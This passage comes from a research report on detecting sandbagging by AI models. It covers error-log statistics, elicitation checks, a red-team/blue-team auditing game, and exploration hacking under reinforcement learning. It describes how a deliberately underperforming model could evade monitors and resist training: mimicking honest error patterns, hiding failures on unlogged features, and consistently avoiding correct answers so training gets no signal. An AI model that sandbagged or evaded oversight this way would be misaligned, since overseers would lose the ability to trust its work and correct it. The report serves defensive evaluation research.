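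This test depends on choosing good comparison models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models agree more on their wrong answers if they come from the same developer, share an architecture or are both accurate. So a prover with an unusual design might make unusual mistakes without sandbagging.

Gan and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model to imitate a weaker one, then compared the two at about the same overall score. The trained model got 41% of the hard questions right, compared with 15% for the weaker model, and it gave the answer D too often. But when two people sorted the mistakes into types, such as errors of calculation or method, the mix was practically the same for both models. On tasks that required a structured command to a software tool, the trained model came close to the weaker one both in how its accuracy varied with difficulty and in its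 mix of errors. Provers in a debate write out arguments or code, so tests based on answer letters don't apply to most of what they do.

### Topic, stakes and signs of being observed

To test whether a prover fails more often where the stakes are high, the overseer has to compare questions of similar difficulty. A simple way is to shuffle the labels:

1. Sort the questions into bands of similar difficulty.
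2. Measure the difference in error rate between high-stakes and low-stakes questions within each band, and average it over the bands.
3. Shuffle the "high-stakes" and "low-stakes" labels at random within each band and measure the difference again.
4. Repeat the shuffle 10,000 times. If fewer than 5% of shuffles give a difference as large as the real one, reject the null hypothesis.

The same procedure works for topics. A rejection shows that the errors depend on something other than measured difficulty. A gap in the prover's training could explain this just as well as a deliberate choice.

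Signs of being observed are easier to test, because the overseer can ask the same question with and without them. Since each question is compared with itself, the overseer doesn't need to estimate how difficult it is. Suppose a prover answers 1,000 questions in both versions. It gets 30 wrong only when the prompt looks like a test and 10 wrong only when it looks like ordinary use. If the signs made no difference, the prover would be equally likely to miss each of those 40 questions in either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.2% of the time.

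Cacioli's first study included such a comparison. In one condition, the models were told that they faced a high-stakes test with close scrutiny, but were not instructed to underperform. Their average accuracy changed by only about 0.1 percentage points. This is reassuring about the three small models tested, which had no evident reason to fail, but it is little evidence about a prover that would hide its reaction to such an obvious cue. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* notes that a person who realises that a supposedly difficult task is easy may likewise recognise the trap and perform normally.

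### How many questions are enough

Even a large difference is hard to detect if errors are rare. To compare error rates p₁ and p₂ at a 5% significance level with 80% power (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the overseer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions in each group. If the prover gets 6% of high-stakes questions wrong and 2% of the others, n is about 370. The log would then contain about 22 errors in one group and seven in the other. If the rates are 2.5% and 2%, n is about 13,800, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the difference.

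The supply of high-stakes questions is usually the limit. If they make up 4% of a prover's work, it takes 9,250 questions to collect 370 of them. A long record of ordinary questions helps, because an overseer who already knows the 2% error rate accurately needs fewer than 200 high-stakes questions to detect a rise to 6%.

An overseer will usually want to test many features, such as the topic, the length, the time of day and the name of the customer. With 20 independent features and a 5% significance level for each, an honest prover has a 64% chance of failing at least one test. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Cacioli started from 1% and had 12 combinations of model and subject, so each needed a p-value below 0.083%.

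With a correction for multiple tests, the number of questions needed grows much more slowly than the number of features tested. Detecting a difference between error rates of 6% and 2% takes about 370 questions in each group for one feature, 710 for 20 features and 890 for 100. But every look at the log counts as another test, so an overseer who checks 20 features each week for a year runs more than 1,000 tests.

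The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when features overlap, as topic and customer name may do. Ali used a less strict method, which takes the largest deviation among several tests and compares it with the largest deviation in each of many simulated honest records. Either method works only if the overseer lists the features in advance. Someone who notices a suspicious pattern and then tests it on the same log has in effect tested every pattern they might have noticed. They can avoid this by using half of the log to look for patterns and the other half to test them.

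### Failures that match honest errors

A prover that knew all these tests could try to make its deliberate failures look exactly like honest errors, but there is reason to think this would help it little. If it failed on the same questions, at the same rates and with the same wrong answers as an honest model, no test of the log could tell the two apart. However, its failures would then benefit it no more than honest errors would. To gain more, it would have to fail more often where failing benefits it more, which would change the pattern of errors.

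In symbols, let x describe everything about a question that matters to the prover. Let h(x) be the honest error rate on such questions, d(x) the prover's actual error rate, and g(x) what a failure is worth to it. Its extra gain per question is

Σ Pr(x) × [d(x) − h(x)] × g(x).

This is zero if d(x) = h(x) for every x. The argument also covers coordinated failures if x describes a whole batch of questions, because the prover must then match how often honest errors occur together.

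The overseer, however, can compare error rates only for the features in the log, so the argument holds only to the extent that the log includes the features that matter to the prover. Suppose 1,000 questions look equally hard, and an honest model would get 10% of them wrong. Fifty of them concern a supplier that the prover wants to protect, but nobody has recorded which supplier each question concerns. An honest model would get about five of those 50 wrong. The prover can fail on all 50 and on 50 others, which keeps its total at 100 errors. It then makes ten times as many errors about the supplier as an honest model would, and the log looks normal. If the overseer had recorded the supplier, the pattern would be obvious.

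A statistical test on the error record also assumes an honest model of the same ability as the baseline. A prover that could get 99% of questions right might imitate a model that gets 80% right. Its errors would match the weaker model's perfectly, but the overseer would lose many correct answers. In a test for dangerous abilities, the low score would itself hide the prover's ability. The error record can't reveal this, so the overseer also needs evidence of what the prover can do at its best.

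Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, use simulations to show how far such imitation can go. Their simulated agent takes 50 tests of dangerous ability and is built to seek a high score, but it passes only if its total stays below a threshold. If it passes, it can act freely for a set period. Dyer and colleagues' statistical test compares how likely each sequence of scores would be from this agent and from one with almost no dangerous ability. With a lenient threshold, the test told the two apart almost perfectly. With the strictest threshold, it became almost useless when passing brought even a moderately long period of freedom, because the agent had to behave almost exactly like the incapable one. Dyer and colleagues also assume that the agent doesn't know about the statistical test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* found that models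 trained to underperform could evade detection methods that looked only at their outputs and written reasoning.

Another weakness is that a deliberate failure can be more useful to the prover than an accidental one in the same place. A prover that accidentally leaves a security hole in a program may not know it is there. If it leaves the same hole on purpose, the logs would be identical, but it would know where the hole is and could use it later. The argument holds only if the prover can't make use of knowing which of its answers are wrong.

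A sandbagging prover doesn't have to match the honest error rate exactly, because the log is finite. Suppose the honest error rate is 2%, and the overseer compares 100 high-stakes questions with 100 others. The prover could add about ten errors to the high-stakes group before the test had an 80% chance of detecting them. With 10,000 questions in each group, it could add about 60. A longer log therefore reduces the rate of deliberate errors a prover can hide but increases the number it can hide. If five well-placed errors are enough to sabotage a project, the test can't reliably detect them with either log.

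The argument is least reassuring when higher-stakes programs are also harder to review, as they often are. Honest errors then already fall where they do the most harm. A prover that copies this pattern gains no more than an honest one would, but the overseer still suffers the harm. The overseer will also struggle to establish how often an honest prover would err. Suppose every monitoring program is long and every payroll program is short. If the prover misses 60% of the faults in the monitoring programs, the overseer can't tell whether an honest prover would have missed 20% or 60%. The overseer can't control for length by comparing similar programs, because no payroll program is as long as a monitoring program.

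When difficulty and stakes are closely but not perfectly correlated, the overseer can separate them with more data. With a correlation of 0.9, the test needs about five times as many questions (1/(1 − 0.9²)), so 370 in each group becomes about 1,900. It is often better to create questions that differ in stakes but not in difficulty. The overseer could plant the same fault in the same piece of code and describe the code as part of the payroll program in one version and part of the monitoring program in the other. The two versions are equally hard, so a difference in how often the prover finds the fault must come from the description. This works only if the prover believes the description, and a capable prover may recognise from the code what the program really does.

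## Testing whether the prover could have answered correctly

A prover can fail deliberately only if it could have succeeded, so an overseer could rule out deliberate failure by showing that the prover lacked the ability. The overseer can't tell from a record of errors whether the prover had that ability.

Showing that the prover could have answered correctly is only weak evidence of sandbagging, because honest provers also fail on questions they could have answered. The size of the gap between its usual performance and the best the overseer can get from it matters more. Suppose a prover finds 60% of the faults in its ordinary work, and the overseer can't get it above 65% by any means. Random errors could explain that gap. If the overseer can get it to 95%, the prover either held back or needed help that it doesn't normally get.

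Elicitation is any procedure for bringing out a model's best performance. It gives only a lower bound on ability, because a procedure that doesn't raise the score may not have worked. Honest models can also score much higher under elicitation than they usually do, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Shu and colleagues' proof tasks.

### Asking in another context

The easiest check is to ask again in a setting where the prover has no apparent reason to fail. A prover that was withholding the answer may now give it, while one that doesn't know it will still fail. If a prover misses a security hole in a monitoring program, the overseer could show the same code to a fresh copy of the prover and describe the code as a student's homework. The new setting must not give away the answer. Asking "Where is the security hole?" would reveal that there is one, and an honest prover that missed it the first time might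 then find it.

*Propensities Please* tests in the opposite direction, by giving the model a reason to fail. The model gets ordinary data-analysis questions but is told that they measure its ability to falsify research. It is also told that it has answered ten correctly so far, and that models that answer more than ten correctly will lose much of their ability. Since the questions are harmless, an overseer can also ask them without this story to see what the model can do. A lower score with the story would show a tendency to sandbag, but not that the model had sandbagged in any earlier test. A normal score wouldn't rule out that tendency, because the model may not have believed the story.

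Any check that changes the context may fail if the prover doesn't believe the new context. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the safety report for the Anthropic model of that name, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model can often tell tests from real use even when it doesn't say so.

The overseer can also ask the prover directly whether it sandbagged. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to several models. Three ordinary models correctly denied everything, but Meta's Llama-3.3-70B falsely answered yes to three questions and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B to six. The larger model's false confessions included imitating a weaker model in tests and sandbagging on computer security challenges when it had tools. Other researchers had used Llama-3.3-70B to build two models, one that does imitate a weaker model and one that does sandbag on those challenges. A confession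 from either would be hard to distinguish from the original model's false confession.

### Noise, probes and fine-tuning

Other checks need access to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* describes earlier work in which Tice and colleagues (2024) added random noise to the weights. Honest models tended to get worse, while sandbagging models sometimes improved. A plausible explanation is that a sandbagging model has to work out the right answer and also suppress it, and noise can disrupt the suppression before it destroys the knowledge. The measure of improvement is

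ξ = (highest accuracy at any noise level) / (accuracy without noise).

A prover that scores 30% normally and 60% at some noise level has ξ = 2. The noise carries no information about the questions, so the prover can't have learned the answers from it. However, honest models will often have ξ slightly above 1, because ξ uses the best result from many noise levels.

Researchers can also use linear probes to look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. A model that knows the right answer and gives a wrong one may be in a different internal state from a model that is honestly mistaken. To train a probe, researchers need examples of both states, which they can get by recording the model's activity while it plays an honest or a dishonest character making simple factual statements. The probe then has to recognise deception in very different tasks. This is a particular weakness for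 tasks such as games, where a model can lose on purpose without stating anything false.

The most direct check is to fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of correct answers. Redwood Research argues that this should bring a sandbagging model up to the level of the examples, or to the limit of its ability to imitate them if that is lower. Its score on similar questions should rise whether the training removes the tendency to sandbag altogether or only teaches the model not to sandbag on this sort of question.

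A failed attempt therefore gives a rough upper limit on ability. If a model trained on a chess grandmaster's moves still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play at that level before. If it reaches grandmaster level, it might have been stronger all along. The upper limit can be wrong when the best method for an AI differs from the human one. For example, a model might fail to break into a computer system by imitating human hackers but succeed by dividing the problem into steps in its own way.

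The overseer can use very few examples to separate hidden ability from new learning. A model can't learn much physics from one solved problem, so a large jump in its score suggests it already knew the physics.

### The auditing game

Researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tried these checks on models whose behaviour the testers didn't know. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of them sandbagging. A blue team of the same size had to identify which ones were sandbagging and on which tasks, and a referee enforced the rules.

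The sandbagging models were model organisms, which researchers build to show a particular behaviour so that they can test a check against a known answer. Each performed well only if its input contained a secret password, which let the referee confirm that the model had the ability. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task. An honest model could score no more than five points below the model the red team had made it from.

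In a trial game with simpler models, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and cleared all three honest ones. For the final game, the red team made the sandbagging models harder to catch and gave two of the honest ones odd habits. The tasks were reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science questions, computer security challenges and noughts and crosses.

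The blue team first had 160 hours to work without training the models, then another 80 hours in which it could train them. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to every sandbagging model and at most 50% to every honest one.

| Model | True behaviour | Blue team's confidence in sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
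| Oak | Sandbagged only on security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly before training and two afterwards. At the end of the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed. Its one correct classification in that phase, Oak, was partly luck. The team was 92% confident that Oak sandbagged on the reasoning puzzles, where Oak didn't, and 75% confident that it sandbagged on the security challenges, where it did. The researchers think the team probably exaggerated its confidence because of the scoring rule, so the percentages aren't a fair measure of its calibration.

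Reading the models' answers misled the blue team. Cedar's mistakes looked like those of the weaker model it imitated, and neither the people nor the AI agents helping them found anything suspicious. However, they did suspect the honest models. One agent took Baobab's score of 49.9% on the science questions as a sign that it was trying to look neither too weak nor too strong. Yew was the small Llama model that the team already had as a trusted reference, with added layers that did nothing. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size and became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed.

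Changing the prompts didn't help much either. The team tried worked examples and 16 other sets of instructions, including Bible verses, which it didn't expect to help an honest model. Honest models often gained as much as the sandbagging ones. The best of many scores also tends to look good by luck. If none of 16 prompts has any effect and each measured score varies by about five points (one standard deviation), the best score will be about nine points above the model's true average. The team suspected Oak of sandbagging on the security challenges after a gain of eight points.

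Probes did better, giving clearly higher deception scores for Cedar than for the trusted reference model on many tasks. Later analysis showed that Cedar's scores fell when it received its password. However, double negatives also set off the probes for Baobab and Oak. The probes raised a false alarm on Maple because the team had compared it with a small set of ordinary conversations; a larger, more varied set removed the effect. On Oak, the probes could not distinguish sandbagging from normal work at all. The blue team didn't know which results to trust and largely ignored the probes, including their correct warning about Cedar.

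When the team fine-tuned Cedar on a single correct example, its scores rose sharply on the tasks where it had been sandbagging, and the team changed its mind about the model. The team didn't have time to try this on Oak with a security challenge. It trained Oak only on other tasks, saw no improvement on the security challenges and wrongly became less suspicious. The researchers later found that fine-tuning on one correct example from a security challenge would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points and probably exposed it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't raise the sandbagging models' scores, although it had worked in earlier studies.

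After the game, the researchers also tried adding noise. The average ξ was 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 where it was performing well. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018) but inconsistent across tasks. In models that had merely been told to sandbag, noise typically doubled the score.

After the game, the researchers also tried a method that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. It found features related to errors and hedging in Cedar and Oak. But in the unmodified Llama-3.3-70B, the most active feature was about explaining a refusal to do something unethical, although the model hadn't refused anything. An auditor could easily have taken that as a sign of sandbagging.

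The two games involved only ten models in total and a single blue team, so the researchers don't claim to have measured how often any of these checks succeeds. They also warn that fine-tuning may work less well on a model that sandbags for reasons of its own than on one with a password. Detectors generally do worse against models that someone has prepared to defeat them.

### When an honest model improves

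Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some honest models. Training on one example raised Baobab's score on the science questions by 10 points, and the blue team still believed it was sandbagging on them. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on part of the reasoning test after training on an example of either reasoning or programming. On noughts and crosses, most models reached almost 100%, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could win or draw by repeating the moves in the example.

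An example may teach an honest but weak model to format its answer so that the marking program recognises it, or to reason before answering. With enough examples, the model may also learn the skill being tested. In each case the overseer sees a higher score, just as when a model stops sandbagging.

A matched control can separate these effects. The overseer takes a model that it trusts to be honest, chosen to be as similar as possible to the prover and with a similar starting score, and trains it in exactly the same way. What matters is then

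excess gain = (prover's gain) − (control's gain).

If the prover rises from 45% to 75% and the control from 45% to 55%, the excess gain is 20 points. The control has to go through every step the prover does, including any selection of the best result. The blue team, for instance, saved several versions of each model during training and kept the one that had gained most. Selecting the best version inflates the gain for honest and sandbagging models alike, so the inflation largely cancels out if the control gets the same treatment.

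A trusted model that closely matches the prover is hard to find. The blue team's only trusted model was a small Llama, while most of the models it had to judge were larger and some came from other developers. Different honest models responded to different prompts, so the Llama's gain was a poor predictor of what another honest model would gain. Several controls would be better, because they would show how much honest models vary. If 20 controls gain between 0 and 12 points, a prover that gains 30 stands out. But a prover more capable than any trusted model has no close match, and it might learn more from a single example just because it is more capable.

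Training the prover on a different task isn't a reliable control. It would work only if an example from one task taught an honest model little about another but still stopped a sandbagging model from sandbagging. Training Cedar on a science question did raise its score by 17 points on the security challenges and 41 points on noughts and crosses. But the honest reference model also improved on reasoning after training on code, and Oak, which sandbagged on only one task, hardly improved on that task after training on others.

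Even a real excess gain doesn't show how much the model was sandbagging. Oak gained 35 points, whereas its password raised its score by only 13, so more than half of the 35-point gain can't have come from undoing the sandbagging that the red team trained into it.

### From a test result to a probability

Suppose 1% of provers sandbag, and a test catches 90% of them but also raises a false alarm on 5% of honest ones. Among 10,000 provers, the test flags 90 of the 100 that sandbag and 495 of the 9,900 that don't. The probability that a flagged prover is sandbagging is

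0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15%. A second test with the same error rates would flag 81 of the 90 sandbagging provers and about 25 of the 495 honest ones, provided that its errors are independent of those of the first. The probability then rises to about 77%.

The second result is much weaker evidence if the two tests raise false alarms for the same reason. In the auditing game, odd habits misled both the probes and the agents that read the answers. If such habits led the second test to flag 40%, instead of 5%, of the honest provers that the first had flagged, 198 honest provers would fail both tests and the probability would be only 29%. If the second test flagged the same provers as the first, the probability would remain at 15%. Overseers should therefore combine tests that go wrong for different reasons, since running the same probe twice on similar questions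 adds little.

A negative result from the first test lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%. That is reassuring only if the test would catch 90% of provers that sandbag in the way this one might.

The probability that a prover who tests positive is sandbagging also depends on how common sandbagging is. Two of the five models in the final game were sandbagging, and at that rate a single positive result puts the probability at 92% instead of 15%. A test that looks convincing in an exercise can therefore give mostly false positives when sandbagging is rare.

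The error rates are hard to estimate. In the trial game, the blue team raised no false alarms on three honest models, but at 95% confidence, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 63%. In the final game, it accused all three honest models. To show that the rate is below 5%, a team would have to test 59 honest models without a false alarm, and those models would have to resemble the ones it will meet in practice.

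### The cost of each mistake

A sandbagger that goes undetected can use the error allowance that the overseer set for honest mistakes. In a test for dangerous abilities, missing one could lead to a deployment with too few safeguards. A false alarm can lead the overseer to discard a useful model or spend weeks investigating a harmless habit. A developer that followed the blue team's first report would have made both mistakes, using Cedar and rejecting three honest models.

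If p is the probability of sandbagging, acting on a positive result is worthwhile when

p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

At a probability of 15%, acting makes sense only if a miss is more than about five and a half times as bad as a false alarm. At 77%, acting makes sense unless a false alarm is more than three times as bad as a miss. The right threshold depends on the action being considered. A 15% probability may justify a second test or closer monitoring, but would rarely justify abandoning a prover.

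An overseer can sometimes correct poor performance without knowing whether it was deliberate. Training on correct examples improves an honest model that was underperforming. It also stops a sandbagging model from holding back on the same kind of task, at least if the sandbagging model behaves like Cedar and Oak. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* therefore recommends that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging from dangerous-capability tests, without first trying to prove it. But many open-ended research tasks have no correct examples to train on, and examples from another model can disrupt the way a reasoning model works. An overseer who never investigates may also fail to learn that a model had aims of its own, which would be a reason to distrust its work elsewhere.

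### Does instructed sandbagging count?

The probability calculation starts with an estimate of how common sandbagging is, which experiments with models built to sandbag can't provide. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, researchers at UK AISI make the related objection that, in the study that gave sandbagging its name, models that answered wrongly when told to may simply have been following instructions.

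The objection extends to studies that give the model a reason to fail rather than ordering it to. The UK AISI researchers argue that many experiments on scheming give a model two conflicting goals and a sinister story, then treat it as alarming when the model sometimes pursues the second goal. A model told to recommend one dessert and then told that another is better might waver in the same way, and nobody would worry. The researchers want experiments to include control conditions to rule out such ordinary explanations. They don't claim that scheming is impossible, or even unlikely in future models.

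Later work supports part of their case. *An Empirical Study of Methods for SFTing Opaque Reasoning* describes training that restored the performance of models instructed to sandbag. The training worked by making the models worse at following instructions in general, not by making them averse to sandbagging, so it might do nothing to a prover that was failing for its own reasons rather than because it was told to. Similarly, noise typically doubled the scores of models told to sandbag but had only a small effect on Cedar and Oak.

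Still, an overseer can learn something from instructed sandbagging. *Lessons from a Chimp* distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Instructed sandbagging is evidence of what a model can do, so it helps show how often a check would miss a model that fails on purpose, which affects the detection rate in the calculation. Experiments with unmodified models are a better guide to the prior probability of sandbagging, and those by Jang and colleagues are fairly reassuring.

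OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's most capable public model at the time, could sandbag in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors. Astra also controlled its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It concludes that auditors need methods that don't rely on reading a model's reasoning.

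The same report describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in which nobody told Astra to misbehave, and it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. That would normally lower the prior probability of sandbagging, but fewer flags are weaker evidence when the model has also become harder to monitor. According to the AI news outlet Transformer, the independent evaluator Apollo Research thought its tests of Astra were of limited use because the model so often recognised that it was being tested.

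Anthropic checked its Claude Mythos Preview model for sandbagging by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 test transcripts from 0 to 10 for signs such as refusals and deliberate inaccuracy, according to the online summary *Sandbagging*. 597 of the transcripts covered biological tasks and came from a version of Mythos without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, since refusals can also lower a score. Such a review could catch a model that fails clumsily or whose reasoning discusses failing, but it would be much less likely to catch one like Cedar, because the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. If a review caught only one such model in five and raised false alarms on 5% of honest ones, a clean result would lower the probability of sandbagging from 1% to only about 0.8%.

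## Training errors away, and exploration hacking

Training a prover to do better can give some evidence about why it fails. A prover that makes random errors will get a question right on some attempts and wrong on others, so reinforcement learning can strengthen the right answers and the error rate should fall. If errors persist after long training on questions the prover can answer, there is reason to suspect that they aren't random.

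Suppose a prover finds the fault in a typical payroll program on 30% of its attempts, and training raises this to 80%. Its success rate on monitoring programs of similar difficulty stays at 0% after the same training. Random errors don't explain this, because they would have left some right answers for training to reinforce. If nothing is wrong with the training, either the prover can't find the faults in the monitoring programs or it is avoiding them.

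### Why training needs some right answers

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, shows how a prover could prevent itself from learning. For each question, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a group of N answers.
2. Each answer receives a reward R, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The training program compares each reward with the group's average μ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the answer's advantage, A = (R − μ)/σ.
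4. An update to the model's weights makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A separate penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from an earlier version of itself.

If one answer in a group of four is right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. But if all four are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the reward then has no effect on the update, which leaves only the penalty. The same happens when all four answers are right.

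If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that a group teaches the model nothing is

Pr(all rewards equal) = p^N + (1 − p)^N.

*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) derives this result and notes that nearly all groups are uninformative when p is small. The chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers falls quickly as right answers become rarer:

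| Chance that an answer is right | Informative groups, 8 answers each | Informative groups, 64 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| One in a million | 0.0008% | 0.006% |

To avoid learning, a prover therefore has to be extremely consistent. Suppose training covers 1,000 questions ten times each and samples a group of eight answers each time, for 80,000 answers in total. If the prover slips and answers correctly once in 10,000 attempts, about eight answers will be right. Each will probably be the only right one in its group, so training will reinforce it especially strongly, with an advantage of about 2.65 compared with 1 when half the group is right.

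Other methods have the same basic weakness. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method, estimates the expected reward with a separate network instead of the group's average, but it also can't reinforce an answer the model never gives. Jang and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that GRPO may be easier to resist, because a model that fails on every answer in a group also lowers the average that the training program compares them with.

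### A definition of exploration hacking

Jang and colleagues define exploration hacking as strategically altering exploration during reinforcement learning in order to influence the result. They also give a formal version. Let Π* be the set of policies (ways of behaving) that the developers hope training will reach, such as all those with an average reward above some level. For a question x, let T*(x) be the set of answers that at least one of these policies would give with probability α or more, where α is a fixed number between 0 and 1. A model outside Π* is exploration hacking if it meets two conditions:

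- Systematic under-sampling: on a non-negligible part of the training questions, the model gives answers in T*(x) with extremely low probability, so training has almost nothing to reinforce.
- Latent capability: the model could give such answers. One sign is that it does so with substantial probability on a question x′ that means nearly the same as x. Another is that a small change to its weights, from θ to some θ′ with ‖θ′ − θ‖ < δ, would make it do so on the questions where it now fails.

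Strategy is part of only the informal definition. An honest model could meet both formal conditions if, for instance, it never thought to divide a certain kind of proof into cases unless the question was reworded. Jang and colleagues describe their signs of latent capability as possible heuristics and invite improvements. A model that meets the formal definition has ability that training isn't reaching, but the overseer needs other evidence to conclude that it is holding back on purpose.

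They distinguish three types by how much the model avoids and why:

| Type | What the model does | What the reward curve shows |
|---|---|---|
| Complete under-exploration | Avoids high-reward answers altogether | Flat, as if the model couldn't learn the task |
| Instrumental partial under-exploration | Improves, but settles well below its best | A rise and then a plateau, as if the model had reached its limit |
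| Terminal partial under-exploration | Seeks reward only through answers that preserve or strengthen behaviour it prefers | Possibly a rise to the maximum, as in successful training |

Complete and instrumental under-exploration can both look like ordinary failure. The instrumental kind may be harder to notice, because developers have a reason to investigate a flat training curve but may accept a modest improvement. In a test for dangerous abilities, a model might improve a little but stop short of the score that would lead to extra safeguards.

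Terminal under-exploration does not have to lower the reward. A model might make sure that all its highly rewarded answers also express some value it wants to keep, so that training strengthens the value along with the skill. This would not show up in the reward curve. Researchers disagree about whether to call it exploration hacking when the model is doing what training rewards.

To recognise a plateau that comes too early, an overseer needs some idea of how much the prover could have improved. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and seeing how good the best ones are. If a trusted model solves 40% of problems on its first attempt and 70% within 64 attempts, a prover that starts at 40% and stops improving at 45% may be leaving good strategies untried.

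### Innocent reasons for a flat curve

An uninformative group is usually no cause for suspicion. *EP-GRPO* (2026) examined the logs of an ordinary training run on mathematics problems with groups of eight answers. All the rewards in a group were the same at nearly 59% of the 16,882 steps. The share rose from about 54% early in training to 62% late. This count includes groups in which every answer was right, so the 59% is not a failure rate.

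One innocent cause is that the reward is too sparse for the model's current ability. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and gets no credit for partial progress, fewer than 1 in 100 groups of eight attempts will contain a success it can learn from. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at several points in training, using models that had been given no reason to hold back, and found that they did worse when a larger share of problems had no right answer in the group (a correlation of −0.86).

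The average success rate can hide how sparse the reward is. Suppose a model gets 50% of its answers right and training uses groups of four. If every question is equally hard, only 12.5% of groups are uninformative because their answers are all right or all wrong. If the model's success rate is 95% on half the questions and 5% on the rest, about 81% are. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, uninformative groups are never rarer when difficulty varies than when every question is equally hard. Of 800 groups of four recorded from one run in the paper, 69% were uninformative.

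The same paper shows how much poor settings can matter. A model trained on school mathematics reached 28.4% accuracy with groups of four and 81.7% with groups of eight. Keeping groups of four but changing the advantage formula gave 73.8%. An overseer who saw only the 28.4% might have suspected the model of sandbagging, although the training settings caused the low score.

Earlier training can also make a model's answers too uniform for it to learn much. In one experiment in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, too much fine-tuning before reinforcement learning left 85% of the groups of sampled answers uninformative at the worst point. Such a model would look much like one that deliberately gave the same poor answer every time.

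Finally, the model may simply lack the ability. To tell these explanations apart, an overseer can change the training and see what happens:

- If the settings are at fault, an honest model of similar ability should also fail to learn, and larger groups or partial credit should help both.
- If the reward is too sparse, easier questions or many more attempts should produce a few right answers, and learning should start from there.
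- If the model lacks the ability, better settings won't help, and neither will a handful of correct examples.
- If the model is exploration hacking, an honest model should learn under the same conditions, and a few correct examples may bring a sudden improvement.

A sudden improvement doesn't prove exploration hacking, for the same reasons that elicitation tests raise false alarms on honest models. The comparison is more informative when the prover learns normally on some questions but not on others of similar difficulty in the same training run, because poor training settings would usually affect both.

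### Models built to resist training

Jang and colleagues tested whether a language model could resist training. They trained model organisms based on Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open-weight model, to fail on certain tasks, then used GRPO to try to recover the hidden ability. As a control, they checked that the same procedure worked on a model they hadn't altered, or on the altered model in another context.

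In the simplest experiments, the models failed on a whole type of task, such as WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions about hazardous biology. A model trained to give varied wrong answers improved from 25% accuracy, the level of guessing, to over 50%. A model trained always to choose the shortest option did not improve, even though it followed its rule only 80% of the time, compared with 95% for the other model.

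The difference is consistent with how GRPO works, since a group of answers to a question provides a training signal only if some are right and some are wrong. If a model's answers to each question are independent and each has a 25% chance of being right, 68% of groups of four are mixed in this way. A model that always picks the shortest option is also right on about a quarter of questions, but its four answers to any question agree, so its groups are never mixed. (A majority vote doesn't remove a fixed error for the same reason.) This may not be the whole explanation, because a model that breaks its rule 20% of the time will still produce some mixed groups. Training may also have strengthened the rule on questions where the shortest option happened to be right.

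Larger groups sped up the recovery of the model with varied answers. With groups of eight instead of four, the model with the fixed rule still stayed near the level of guessing in most runs, but in one run its resistance broke down after about 500 steps. (A step is one update to the model's weights.)

Instructions alone produced much weaker resistance. On KernelBench, where the model writes fast programs for graphics chips, a model told to underperform recovered its full ability within 100 steps, while one trained to underperform stayed well below that level for over 500. Jang and colleagues think instructed models follow the strategy too inconsistently, and that the effect of an instruction wears off quickly as training changes the weights.

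A model that fails on every task of one kind is easier to notice than one that fails only when its input suggests it is being observed. For BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, the researchers therefore made the failure depend on a trigger, a line of code that loads a software package for safety tests. The altered model passed about 65% of the test cases without the trigger, as the original did, and about 20% with it. When the trigger was present, its programs ran without crashing but contained logical errors.

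How well this model resisted depended on how long the researchers had trained it to fail. After 40 steps of this training, reinforcement learning raised its performance with the trigger to two or three times the starting level. After 180 steps, its performance with the trigger stayed flat during reinforcement learning, while its performance without the trigger remained high. The pattern held under three other training settings. On separate test problems, however, the model trained for 180 steps improved slightly with the trigger, about as much as it did without the trigger.

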